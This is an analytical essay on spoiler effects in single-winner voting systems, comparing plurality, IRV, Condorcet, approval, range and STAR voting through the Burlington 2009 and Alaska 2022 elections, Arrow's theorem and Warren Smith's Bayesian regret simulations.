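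| | Burlington 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First places | Wright 3,297, Kiss 2,982, Montroll 2,554 | Peltola 75,799, Palin 58,973, Begich 53,810 |
| IRV runoff | Kiss 4,314, Wright 4,064 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
| Losing finalist removed | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,477 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |

The Burlington election follows the same pattern as the 100-voter election, with Wright as Left, Kiss as Right and Montroll as Centre. Wright had the most first places and would have won under plurality, but he lost to each of the others one-on-one. If he had not run, Montroll would have beaten Kiss.

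In a squeeze like this, extra support can even make the winner lose. If 750 of Wright's supporters had moved Kiss up to first place, Wright would have had 2,547 first places, seven fewer than Montroll, and IRV would have eliminated Wright instead. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927. Burlington repealed IRV after the election.

FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, argues in *Defining the spoiler effect* that it is misleading to call Wright a spoiler, because people often use the word for minor candidates like Nader and Wright was one of the strongest in the race. Miller also describes Wright as clearly viable but counts him as a spoiler, because the definition makes no exception for strong candidates. IRV does solve the Nader problem, but a strong candidate can still change who wins by taking a rival's place in the runoff, as happened in Burlington.

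In Alaska, the losing finalist was Sarah Palin, who would also have lost to either of the other two candidates one-on-one. Mary Peltola won under IRV and would have won under plurality too, so Palin was a spoiler under both systems. Nick Begich trailed Palin by 5,163 first-choice votes. If 2,582 of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had ranked Begich first, IRV would have eliminated Palin and elected Begich. These voters would also have got Begich, whom they preferred to Peltola, if 6,000 of them had stayed home, because IRV would then have eliminated Palin first.

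Begich was the majority's choice over Peltola only among voters who ranked at least one of the two. The 87,859 voters who preferred him to her were 47% of everyone who ranked any of the three candidates. Another 21,272 people voted for Palin alone, so their ballots show no preference between Begich and Peltola.

The three candidates ran again in November 2022, along with a fourth who won less than 2% of the vote. Begich and Palin again split the Republican vote, but this time Peltola was the Condorcet winner and the election had no spoiler.

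### How often spoilers occur

In a 2023 paper, David McCune and Jennifer Wilson found spoilers in two of 170 American ranked elections. According to Miller, they also used several methods to show that spoilers were considerably less common under IRV than under plurality. Graham-Squire and McCune's larger study covers 182 American elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority. Three, or 1.6%, had a spoiler: Burlington, Alaska and a 2021 council election in Minneapolis. A candidate with a first-round majority wins under IRV whichever losers withdraw, so including the hundred or more American elections with such a winner would lower the rate to about 1%.

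*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) is a more recent collection of 538 American ranked elections, 28 of them for officers of the American Psychological Association. IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner in Burlington and Alaska, and two other elections had no Condorcet winner. One was the Minneapolis election, where Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah, the IRV winner, beat Arab by 15. The other was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where Mike Hutchinson won under IRV but lost one-on-one to Pecolia Manigo by 46 votes.

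All four elections fail the removal test, which gives a failure rate of at least 0.7%. The true rate could be higher because, with more than three candidates, removing some of the losers can make even a Condorcet winner lose. In the Minneapolis election, removing Arab would make Gordon the winner, but Holliday and Pacuit's definition would not count Arab as a spoiler because voters preferred Arab to Gordon.

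In a December 2025 article, Volić, Schultz and McCune report on about 2,000 ranked elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland and 60 million simulated ones. Spoilers occurred up to 15 times as often under plurality as under IRV. The article favours ranked voting, and Volić directs the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, which ran the study. That should not affect the direction of the result, since Miller's argument guarantees it for three candidates. The size of the gap is less certain, because ranked ballots from IRV elections show who would have won under plurality only if voters and candidates would have behaved the same way.

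The low rates for IRV may also reflect how rarely three strong candidates face each other. Miller tested this on 2,642 English parliamentary contests from 1992 to 2010, in which Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats nearly always fielded the main candidates. Spoilers affected 11.3% of the contests under plurality and 4.6% under IRV. These rates rely on second choices that Miller had to estimate from national surveys, not on actual ranked ballots.

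Spoiler rates rose steeply as the third candidate got closer to the other two. Under IRV there were no spoilers until that candidate had about 10% of first choices. The rate was 1% to 8% when the candidate had 10% to 25%, and at least 50% in closer races. The three spoiled elections in the American study fit this pattern. Counting only the last three candidates in each race, Montroll, Begich and Gordon each came third, with 29%, 29% and 31% of first choices.

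Candidates may also avoid such races by not standing or by withdrawing. The independent Al Gross withdrew before Alaska's special election, which would otherwise have had four candidates. According to doc.surf's *Spoiler effect*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, party leaders pressed the Republican Nancy Dahlstrom to leave Alaska's 2024 House race to avoid a repeat of 2022. This evidence is thin, but races that candidates avoid in this way would appear in the data as elections without spoilers.

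The American record therefore shows that IRV rarely has a spoiler in the races it now decides. It is much weaker evidence about places where three strong candidates regularly compete. Miller's estimates suggest that spoilers would be more common in such places, though plurality would still do worse than IRV.

### Which candidates IRV and Condorcet methods favour

If voters are spread evenly along a line and prefer the nearest candidate, a Condorcet method always elects the candidate closest to the median voter. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg proved a weaker guarantee for IRV, which is that the winner comes from between one-sixth and five-sixths of the way along the line if any candidate stands there. The squeeze can therefore eliminate the most central candidate, but it cannot elect an extreme candidate over a moderate one. Their later paper, *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025),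 shows that this protection disappears if voters are spread evenly over a rectangle or a higher-dimensional box.

IRV can also elect candidates who look weak by other measures. In the 100-voter example, Right wins under IRV but has the fewest Borda points. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) looked for such results in models and in real three-candidate elections. In most models, the chance that IRV elects the weakest candidate by a given measure is at most 5%. It is higher when voters are extremely polarized.

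In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) use simulated elections and the Alaska result to argue that IRV will not cure polarization. Their simulations place voters on a line using a large American survey, draw four of them at random as candidates, and assume that everyone ranks all four. Condorcet winners then tend to be much closer to the median voter than IRV winners are.

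McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, repeated the exercise, first with complete rankings and then with voters who could leave distant candidates unranked, misjudge where candidates stand, or stay at home. With complete rankings, the average IRV winner in a polarized version of Alaska was 36% farther from the median than the average Condorcet winner. With the less orderly voters, the gap shrank by about 35% in Alaska and 75% in Michigan and almost disappeared in many states, mainly because voters left candidates unranked.

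The gap closed largely because the Condorcet winners became less moderate. To see how this can happen, suppose that among the 100 voters, Left and Right supporters rank only their favourites, while Centre's supporters still rank everyone. Centre now loses to Left by 25 to 40 and to Right by 25 to 35, and Right still beats Left by 52 to 48. Right is therefore both the Condorcet winner and the IRV winner, and no candidate is a spoiler, although nobody's opinion has changed. A spoiler can therefore be missing from the published rankings when voters rank only some of the candidates.

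## Whether approval and range voting remove the spoiler effect

Approval and range voting have no spoilers if voters would rate each candidate the same way whoever else is standing, but otherwise both systems can have them. Supporters often claim that the systems have no spoilers at all. The Center for Election Science's *The Spoiler Effect*, for example, states that spoilers are possible under every ranked system but not under range voting or its simplest form, approval voting.

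### The fixed-ballot argument

A candidate's total includes only the marks or scores that voters give that candidate. Removing a losing candidate from every ballot, with no other changes, therefore leaves the other totals and the winner the same. In the honest range count of the 100-voter election, Centre still beats Right by 700 to 418 if Left withdraws.

The argument also works for range voting with averages, because a candidate's average depends only on that candidate's own scores. It doesn't work for STAR voting, because removing one finalist lets the third-placed candidate into the runoff, where they may beat the other finalist.

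### What Arrow's theorem covers

Supporters often add that approval and range voting escape an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. The theorem concerns procedures that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into a single group ranking. Arrow proved that no such procedure can meet three conditions at once. The group must rank A above B whenever every voter does, and no single voter can always get their way. The third condition, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", is that the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, whatever they think of C.

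Independence is related to the removal test, but it compares two sets of opinions about the same candidates, while the removal test keeps the opinions and changes the list of candidates. Arrow blurred the two when he illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the poll, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, call the removal test's requirement "menu independence" and argue that Arrow assumed it without listing it as a condition.

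Arrow's theorem does not cover range ballots because they contain more than rankings. A voter who grades A good and B acceptable has the same ranking as one who grades A good and B terrible, but their ballots differ. The encyclopedia restates independence for such ballots to require that the group's ranking of A and B depend only on the grades voters give to A and B. Adding up scores satisfies this version and Arrow's other conditions.

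Range voting still fails the original version of Arrow's independence condition. Suppose one voter scores A 10 and B 9, and another scores B 10 and A 5. B leads by 19 to 15. If the first voter lowers B to 0, A leads by 15 to 10, although neither voter changed their ranking. The range voting campaign's page *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem* acknowledges in its "fine print" that range voting satisfies some published wordings of the condition and not others. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that letting voters grade candidates "changes the nature of voting". According to the campaign, he also thought that range voting with three or four levels was probably the best system for electing one winner.

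Arrow deliberately left out strength of feeling because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person feels does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless those strengths can also be compared between people. Range voting makes that comparison whenever it adds one voter's score of 7 to another's. Whether it escapes Arrow's theorem therefore depends on what a 7 means, and for many voters that may depend on who else is standing.

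### When voters mark their ballots again

Suppose each of the 100 voters marks only their favourite, and Left wins with 40 votes to Right's 35 and Centre's 25. According to the fixed-ballot argument, Right is not a spoiler, because Left would still beat Centre by 40 to 25 without Right. But that count leaves Right's 35 supporters with blank ballots, although they all prefer Centre to Left. If they marked Centre instead, Centre would win by 60 to 40, and Right would be a spoiler, just as under plurality.

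Smith warns that a voting system can have a property when judged by the ballots but lack it when judged by voters' private utilities. Range voting always elects the Condorcet winner according to its own ballots, because the candidate with the highest total outscores each rival, but it may not elect the Condorcet winner according to voters' private preferences. The same distinction applies to spoilers.

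In *Approval Voting Is A Bad Idea*, the programmer Bram Cohen objects that the no-spoiler claim assumes voters' feelings are as simple as their ballots. On that assumption, someone who marked both Alice and Bob would have to waste their vote in a race between those two. A supporter of approval voting replies in a comment that no researcher claims this, and that the simulations in which approval voting does well give voters a full range of utilities. That is a fair defence of the simulations, but they measure how good the winners are and don't show that removing a loser would leave the winner in place.

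Cohen's assumption describes one case in which the claim is true even if voters mark their ballots again. In *Approval voting and Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, Maniquet and Mongin (2014) consider voters who sort all candidates into two classes, such as satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and are indifferent within each class. They prove that, for such voters, approval voting is the only procedure that satisfies independence, treats all voters alike, and respects both unanimous preferences and unanimous indifference. For these voters, approval voting also gives the same result as majority voting between each pair. But each of the 100 voters has three levels of preference, as do the voters in most of the disputed examples.

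If voters' preferences are finer than approve or disapprove, anyone who prefers one of two remaining candidates does best to mark only that one. A two-candidate approval race is then an ordinary majority vote. So if voters mark new ballots after a candidate drops out, a three-candidate approval election has a spoiler exactly when its winner is not the Condorcet winner. Miller's result for plurality and IRV is the same.

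This helps approval voting where polls are good. Voters who follow Laslier's leader rule elect the Condorcet winner if their expectations settle, and that candidate would still win if any of the losers withdrew.

Adding a candidate whom everybody hates can change the winner if polls wrongly show that candidate as likely to win, a point Smith credits to David Pennock in a footnote. Suppose 55 voters rate A 10, B 6 and C 0, while 45 rate B 10, A 4 and C 0. Without C, A wins by 55 to 45. Then suppose C runs, a poll puts C first and B second, and everyone follows Smith's moving-average rule. All 100 voters mark B to stop C. The 55 also mark A, but the 45 do not, because 4 is below the average of their ratings for B and C. B wins by 100 to 55, and C gets no marks.

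### Rescaled range ballots

Smith's claim that this kind of candidate cannot affect honest range voters is true only if those voters keep the same scores whoever is standing. Many voters might instead rescale, giving their favourite on the ballot 10 and their least favourite 0, so that their score for any other candidate depends on who those two are. In the table, 55 voters prefer A to B, 45 prefer B to A, and everyone rescales.

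| Utilities of the 55 | Utilities of the 45 | Range totals with D | Range totals without D | Higher total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10, B 9, D 0 | B 10, D 5, A 0 | B 945, A 550, D 225 | A 550, B 450 | B, 945 to 550 |
| A 10, B 9, D 0 | B 10, A 1, D 0 | B 945, A 595, D 0 | A 550, B 450 | B, 945 to 595 |
| A 10, B 7, D 0 | B 10, A 9, D 9 | B 835, A 550, D 0 | A 550, B 450 | A, 955 to 835 |

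In the first row, D comes last, but B wins only because D is standing. Once D withdraws, B becomes the 55 voters' least favourite candidate, and those who rescale lower their score for B from 9 to 0. Even if only 44 of the 55 rescale, A wins by 550 to 549.

D is a spoiler by the removal test, but its effect is not obviously a fault. If utilities are comparable, B is much the better choice, since the 55 voters lose very little when B wins and the 45 lose a great deal when A wins. With D on the ballot, the votes show how small the first group's preference is. Peitler and Schlag defend this use of other options with an example from the economist David Pearce. Four children prefer an option that gives each of them 1,001 toys to one that gives each of them 1,000, but the first option lets a fifth child die. The extra toys win by four votes to one. Only a comparison with other outcomes, such as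 the death of one of the four, shows how little the extra toy matters.

In the third row, D's entry makes the result worse. The 45 voters rate all three candidates between 9 and 10, so they have little at stake, but rescaling stretches their one-point preference for B over A to the full 10. A has the higher total utility and wins without D, but B wins when D runs. A losing candidate can therefore make the result better or worse, and the ballots look much the same in both cases.

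Someone who believes in majority rule would elect A in all three rows, because 55 voters rank A first. The Center for Election Science argues that majority rule cannot always be right. Suppose 35% of voters rank X, Y, Z, 33% rank Y, Z, X, and 32% rank Z, X, Y. If X is the best choice, X should still be the best choice after Y drops out, but 65% prefer Z to X. Likewise, a majority prefers X to Y if Z drops out, and Y to Z if X drops out. Majority rule therefore conflicts with the idea that the best option never depends on which others are available. This does not show that B should win in the table, where the voters' preferences don't form a cycle.

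### Fixed standards

Rescaling causes a spoiler effect only when voters measure candidates against each other. If they used a fixed standard, their scores would not change when someone withdrew. Economists have studied rescaling under the name relative utilitarianism, a rule that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens prove that this is the only rule satisfying a weakened set of Arrow's conditions, changed mainly to let the group's ranking respond to how strongly people feel. The range voting campaign cites their theorem as support.

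The theorem applies to a fixed list of alternatives. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Dhillon and Mertens assume the list is broad enough to include each person's best and worst possible outcomes. Otherwise, adding an option that everyone likes less than another option can change the ranking of the rest, as D does in the second row.

Peitler and Schlag show that each choice of list violates one of the two conditions. Rescaling to the candidates on the ballot satisfies independence but not menu independence, so A wins without D and B wins with D. Rescaling to all possible candidates, whether or not they are standing, satisfies menu independence but not independence. In the first row, B wins by 945 to 550 even if D withdraws. But if the 55 voters came to think D as good as B, B's score from them would fall to 0 and A would win, although D isn't on the ballot. Peitler and Schlag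 prove that no rule can satisfy both conditions while treating everyone alike, respecting unanimous preferences and ranking the options consistently.

Their analysis also shows that if voters rescale their scores to the candidates on the ballot, a candidate can be a spoiler only by being some voter's sole favourite or sole least favourite. Removing anyone else leaves every voter with a candidate at least as good and one at least as bad, so the remaining scores don't change.

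Real ballots could ask voters to use 10 for the best mayor they can imagine and 0 for the worst. But in a two-candidate race, a voter who honestly scored two ordinary candidates 6 and 5 on that scale would have a tenth of the influence of one who scored them 10 and 0.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki try to keep the standard fixed by using words instead of numbers. Under their system, majority judgment, voters grade each candidate on a scale such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. Balinski and Laraki insist that voters must share a "common language" of grades. If voters in the first row kept the scores shown there as fixed grades, D would not be a spoiler under either majority judgment or range voting. Majority judgment would elect A, whose median is 10 to B's 9, and range voting would elect B, whether or not D ran.

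Voters may find it difficult to share a language of grades. The philosopher Michael Morreau observes that people read grades somewhat differently from one another and from one case to the next. He also proved that if voters' thresholds can differ greatly, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem holds again. Darlington (2017) would give up independence altogether, because voters' opinions of candidates who drop out contain useful information about those who remain. In some of the simulations he cites, majority judgment did substantially worse than other systems. Those simulations assume that the most central candidate is the best, which favours systems that elect compromise candidates.

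### Candidates' decisions to stand

Spoilers also affect who runs. In 2001, Bhaskar Dutta and colleagues called a system candidate stable if no candidate can get a result they prefer by withdrawing while everyone else stays in. According to *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025), they proved that if every candidate likes themselves best but may have any opinion of the others, the only candidate-stable system that always elects a unanimous favourite is a dictatorship. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes no candidates vote. If some do, other systems can meet both conditions.

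The theorem concerns systems that use rankings. With fixed approval ballots, no loser can change the result by withdrawing, so every candidate can safely run. If voters would mark new ballots after a withdrawal, candidates face the same choice as under plurality. In the 100-voter election, if each voter marks only one candidate, a Right candidate who prefers Centre to Left, as their supporters do, should withdraw.

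*New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013) describes models with "lazy" candidates, for whom running has a small cost. With fixed approval ballots, a lazy candidate who expects to lose has no reason to run, because running would neither help an ally nor hurt an opponent. These models leave out other reasons real candidates may run, such as gaining publicity or building a party.

Rescaling creates a different incentive, which is to recruit a candidate who cannot win. In the second row of the table, every voter ranks D last and gives D no points, but D's presence makes B the winner. B's backers would therefore gain by persuading D to stand. This works only if voters rescale their scores around a candidate with no chance. Strategic voters would ignore D and give the top score to one of A and B and the bottom score to the other.

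### Alaska's ballots under approval and STAR voting

Supporters could make the weaker claim that approval voting has fewer spoilers than its rivals. In Florida, for example, a Nader supporter could have marked Gore as well. This claim is hard to test because approval ballots always pass the removal test and don't record whom voters would have marked next. Ranked ballots do record voters' next choices, and Clelland used the ballots from Alaska's August 2022 special election to estimate who would have won under approval and STAR voting.

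In the approval model, the 56,309 voters who ranked one candidate mark only that candidate. The other 132,273 mark their first choice and not their last, and any share of them may also mark their second. In the STAR model, voters give their first choice 5 points, their second 1 to 4 and their last 0. Those who ranked only one candidate give the other two 0. These assumptions produce the following ranges.

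| | Approval marks | STAR points, scoring round |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 to 94,918 | 398,114 to 455,471 |
| Palin | 58,973 to 90,671 | 326,563 to 421,657 |
| Begich | 53,810 to 135,266 | 350,506 to 594,874 |

In theory, any of the three candidates could win under approval voting. Palin would need most of Begich's Republican supporters to approve her, few of her own supporters to approve him, and almost no one to approve a candidate from the other party. If every group approves its second choice at the same rate, Palin cannot win, and Begich overtakes Peltola once about 36% of the voters who ranked more than one candidate approve their second choice. Clelland gives this threshold as 1.36 approvals per ballot and compares it with approval elections in Fargo and St. Louis. In the six St. Louis races with exactly three candidates, voters approved an average of 1.1 or 1.2 candidates.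 Clelland concludes that Peltola would probably still have won.

The comparison overstates how hard Begich's task was, because the 1.36 figure excludes voters who ranked only one candidate. Including them lowers the threshold to about 1.25 marks per ballot, only slightly above the St. Louis averages. The St. Louis races were also local and nonpartisan, and voters may behave differently in a statewide contest between parties.

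Different groups also probably wouldn't mark second choices at the same rate, since strategic voters would respond to the polls. Suppose everyone expected Peltola to finish first and Palin second, and followed the leader rule. Clelland's rankings then give Peltola 91,266 marks, Begich 87,859 and Palin 86,026. Peltola wins, but Begich comes second instead of Palin. If a poll had shown this before the election, many Begich supporters who marked Peltola to stop Palin would no longer have done so. Peltola would have fallen to 79,451, and Begich would have won. The approval voting result could therefore have depended on whether voters saw Palin or Begich as Peltola's main rival.

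If Peltola had won, Palin would have been a spoiler again, assuming that in a race without Palin, each voter with a preference between Begich and Peltola would have marked only the one they preferred.

Begich's position is much stronger under STAR voting because, as the Condorcet winner, he only has to reach the runoff to win. Even if everyone gives their second choice a single point, he reaches it with 350,506 points to Palin's 326,563. Clelland finds that Begich could miss the runoff only if his supporters scored Palin generously and few other voters gave him more than the minimum. Peltola would then beat Palin in the runoff, and Palin would be a spoiler even if nobody changed a score.

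This result assumes that everyone who ranked a second choice would give that candidate at least 1 point. Clelland expects this because voters will want a say in the runoff, but some might give their second choice 0 anyway. If the average score for second choices was the same in every group and below about half a point, Palin would reach the runoff instead of Begich.

The ballots record only the order of voters' preferences, so neither model can measure how strongly voters preferred one candidate to another, or whether those who ranked only one candidate disliked the other two equally. The models also can't show whether a different system would have changed the campaign. Second choices can change quickly too. The share of Peltola's voters who ranked Begich over Palin fell from 62% to 42% between August and November 2022. Under the same assumptions, Begich would have needed approval from about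 three-quarters of the voters who ranked him second to win an approval election in November, and Peltola would have won under STAR whatever scores voters gave their second choices.

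## Bayesian regret and Smith's simulation of 2000

In a simulated election, the programmer can calculate how much voters lose if the wrong candidate wins, because the program gives every voter a utility for every candidate before anyone votes. That loss can't be calculated from Alaska's rankings.

Regret, the total utility that voters lose by not electing the best candidate, is easier to interpret per voter. In the 100-voter election, Centre gives voters an average utility of 7.00 points, Left 4.32 and Right 4.18. Regret is therefore 2.68 points per voter if Left wins and 2.82 if Right wins. Choosing the winner at random would give an average regret of 1.83, so honest plurality and honest IRV both do worse than random choice in this election.

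Bayesian regret averages over a very large number of elections with randomly drawn utilities, because one electorate built to make the systems disagree is poor evidence about elections in general.

### Earlier versions of the measure

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that an impartial person, equally likely to be anyone in society, would judge outcomes by everyone's average utility. Smith traces the idea of judging voting systems this way to Robert Bordley, who gave Harsanyi part of the credit.

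Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, used a close relative of regret called effectiveness. It is the winner's expected advantage over a random candidate, as a share of the best candidate's advantage over a random candidate. In terms of regret,

effectiveness = 1 − (regret of the system) / (regret of a random winner),

which is the scale that later writers call voter satisfaction efficiency. A GitHub user, endolith, in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*, transcribed the formulas. Weber drew every utility independently between 0 and 1 and assumed voters who know nothing about each other and vote as well as they can. For m candidates and a very large electorate, the effectiveness of plurality is then √(3m)/(m + 1), and that of Borda's system is √(m/(m + 1)). With three candidates that gives 75% for plurality and 86.6% for Borda, and approval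 voting scores 87.5%. With ten candidates plurality falls to about 50% and Borda's system rises to 95%. With two candidates every system scores 81.6%, because a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel.

Bordley (1983), in *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation*, compared six systems by computer and thought approval voting was a good choice for mass elections. Bordley (1985), in *A precise method for evaluating election schemes*, refined the measure and ranked Borda's system first, followed by Copeland's system (which elects the candidate who wins the most two-way contests), approval voting and majority rule. According to Smith, no such study had included range voting before 2000.

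### How Smith ran the elections

Smith's program repeated four steps:

1. It drew the utilities. In the simplest version, every voter gets an independent random number between 0 and 1 for every candidate. In the version with issues, every voter and every candidate gets a random position between −1 and 1 on each issue. The program multiplies the voter's position by the candidate's, adds up the products over all issues, adds a random amount, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
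2. It filled in the ballots. Honest range voters rescale their opinions to the candidates standing. Honest approval voters mark every candidate above their own average, and honest voters with ranked ballots give their true order. Strategic voters look at a poll first and push the two frontrunners as far apart as the ballot allows.
3. It counted the ballots and found the winner.
4. It worked out the regret, which Smith then averaged over all the elections.

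Smith ran the program with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 voters, two to five candidates, and six ways of drawing utilities: plain random numbers, one to four issues, and bell-curve random numbers that stand in for an unlimited number of issues. This gives 144 combinations. Each average covers between 666,666 and 20 million elections, and Smith puts the margin of error at about 0.3%, so the study's assumptions are more open to doubt than its sampling. Thirteen of the thirty entries compared are strategic versions of other entries, and some are deliberately bad rules, such as picking a random winner.

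The table gives the results for five candidates in two of the settings. If no candidate wins every two-way contest, the Condorcet method used here elects the one whose defeats have the smallest total margin.

| System | Random utilities, 20 voters: honest | Random utilities, 20 voters: strategic | Two issues, 50 voters: honest | Two issues, 50 voters: strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.049 | 0.316 | 0.054 | 0.231 |
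| Borda | 0.131 | 0.702 | 0.101 | 0.484 |
| Approval | 0.206 | 0.316 | 0.165 | 0.231 |
| Condorcet | 0.222 | 0.863 | 0.146 | 0.590 |
| IRV | 0.323 | 0.915 | 0.238 | 0.611 |
| Plurality | 0.486 | 0.915 | 0.379 | 0.611 |
| Random winner | 1.502 | 1.502 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

These figures are totals for the whole electorate. With 20 voters and random utilities, a random candidate has a total utility of 10 on average, and the best of five has about 11.5. Honest range voting elects winners with a total of about 11.45, compared with 11.0 for honest plurality and 10.6 for strategic plurality.

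Smith compared voting systems separately for honest and strategic voters, and range voting had the lowest regret, or tied for it, in all 144 settings. His results are also consistent with older work. On Weber's scale, honest Borda voting in the first column scores 91.3%, exactly what the formula gives for five candidates. Honest plurality scores 67.6%, compared with 64.5% from the formula, which applies to far larger electorates. Borda, Copeland, approval and plurality finish in the order that Bordley reported in 1985.

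### Why honest range voting still has regret

Honest range voting still picks some wrong winners because rescaling hides how strongly voters feel. With two candidates, rescaling turns range voting into a majority vote, so every serious system has the same regret, 0.142 with 20 voters and random utilities.

Rescaling does less damage when there are more candidates. Honest range voting's regret falls from 0.142 with two candidates to 0.093 with three, 0.067 with four and 0.049 with five, while honest plurality's rises from 0.142 to 0.486. Range voting improves because the program draws utilities as random numbers from 0 to 1. The average gap between two such numbers is a third of the scale, and the average gap between the highest and lowest of five is two-thirds. With more candidates, each voter's favourite and least favourite are therefore closer to 1 and 0 on average, and rescaling stretches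 the utilities less.

Range voting thus benefits from the model's assumption that everyone's utilities come from the same range. If some voters had ten times as much at stake as others, a rescaled ballot would not show it, however many candidates ran.

### Voters who know little

Steven Brams told Smith that range voting might work well only for informed voters, since "half the electorate doesn't know who the vice president is". Smith responded by adding errors to the utilities each voter acted on, while still measuring regret with the true ones. The errors came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.49 or 0.99, while the true utilities ranged only from 0 to 1. In some runs, voters knew certain candidates better than others.

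Range voting still came first, but the gaps between systems were much smaller, and voters' ignorance added far more regret than a poor voting system did. With 200 voters, five candidates and the larger errors, honest range voting had a regret of 3.49, honest IRV 3.70, honest plurality 3.86, strategic plurality 4.22 and a random winner 4.75. Smith notes that all the serious systems were now within a factor of 1.3 of each other, compared with a factor of 10 when voters knew their own interests. On Weber's scale, honest range voting captured about 26% of the possible gain and honest plurality about 19%.

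The near-tie is an extreme result because the errors are more than three times as large as the spread of the utilities. The smaller errors Smith simulated had a weaker version of the same effect.

### Frontrunners chosen in advance

Strategic voters need to know who is ahead. Smith's paper and the campaign's explainer, *Bayesian Regret for Dummies*, both describe polling a random sample of voters. The simulation itself, however, always treats candidate 1 as the frontrunner, candidate 2 as second, and so on, whatever the voters want. Smith argues that this loses nothing because the program draws every candidate's utilities in the same way, but it means the two frontrunners are, in effect, picked at random.

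By Smith's Theorem 8, therefore, plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods with strategic voters all elect the majority's choice between the two frontrunners. Strategic plurality voters vote for whichever frontrunner they prefer. Strategic IRV voters rank that frontrunner first and the other last, so the two frontrunners receive all the first-place votes and meet in the final round. Under a Condorcet method, the more popular frontrunner is ranked first on more than half the ballots and so beats everyone. This is why strategic IRV and strategic plurality have the same regret in the table. The Condorcet figure differs only because ties are common among 20 voters. Smith calls the theorem "very damning testimony" against the ranked systems.

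Smith's list also includes a rule that picks two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. Its regret is 0.91523, almost the same as strategic plurality's 0.91522.

In the 100-voter example, if the frontrunners are Left and Right, strategic plurality, IRV and Condorcet voting all elect Right by 52 to 48, a loss of 2.82 points per voter. Strategic range and approval voters also give one frontrunner the top score and the other the bottom score, but all 100 give Centre the top score too, so Centre wins. They can do this because any number of candidates can share the top score, whereas a ranked ballot has only one first place. This advantage does not depend on how the frontrunners were picked.

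The size of range voting's advantage depends on how the frontrunners are chosen. If an honest poll of first choices named them, strategic plurality and IRV voters would elect the majority's choice between the top two, exactly as honest voters do in a two-round election. Smith's tables include that system, and in the first setting its regret is 0.427, less than half the 0.915 for strategic plurality. Strategic range voters would presumably gain from better polls too, so 0.427 can't be compared directly with their 0.316. But much of the threefold gap between strategic plurality and strategic range voting comes from voters backing frontrunners who were chosen without regard to their popularity.

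A poll can also mislead. A poll of the 100 voters would put Left and Right in front because Centre's support is broad but shallow. A simulation with real polls would include such cases as often as they arose.

### Honest ballots against strategic ballots

In each simulated election, either every voter is honest or every voter is strategic. Comparisons within each group favour range voting, but comparisons across the groups are much closer. In the first setting, strategic range voting has a regret of 0.316. Honest Borda voting (0.131) and honest Condorcet voting (0.222) have much lower regret, and honest IRV (0.323) has nearly the same. With three candidates instead of five, honest IRV has slightly lower regret than strategic range voting (0.219 against 0.226). The campaign's *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically* quotes the journalist William Poundstone, who reproduced the results for 200 voters,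 five candidates and two issues as the most realistic setting. In that setting, range voting at its worst beats IRV at its best, but Poundstone warned that this is not always so.

Range voting's lead depends on whether its voters would be more strategic than voters with ranked ballots. Smith concedes that Condorcet voting would have lower regret if its voters voted honestly while range voters exaggerated, but he thinks this would happen only if Condorcet voters were deluded about their own interests.

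Critics think strategic voting is quite likely under range voting. In the comments on *Asset or approval voting =?= sortitional selection* (2013), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing officials by lottery, one critic argued that a strategic Condorcet vote helps only in rare cases, when a voter can foresee a cycle, whereas exaggerating on a range ballot helps even a voter who knows nothing about other voters. Clay Shentrup of the Center for Election Science accepted the point about range ballots, but replied that Condorcet voters don't need to foresee a cycle to vote strategically, just as a Nader supporter could vote for Gore without being sure that it would matter. Shentrup added that many people exaggerate by instinct on any ballot.

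Smith's program takes the shares of honest and strategic voters as inputs. Smith guessed that about 10% of range voters would be honest, but these runs don't cover such a mixture. Even if they did, average regret would hide part of its effect, because strategic voters could gain at the expense of honest ones while total utility stayed the same.

### Utilities drawn, not measured

The simulation did not use real voters' opinions. In the version with issues, it calculates how much a voter values a candidate by multiplying their positions, whereas most models of elections, including many later simulations, measure the distance between them. On a single issue, a voter at 0.5 gets 0.25 from a candidate who shares that position and 0.5 from a candidate at 1, before the random amount is added. Voters therefore tend to prefer the most extreme candidate on their own side, and a candidate at 0 gives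 every voter zero on the issue. The squeezed centre candidate of Burlington or Alaska, whom voters like because of nearby positions, has no clear counterpart in this model.

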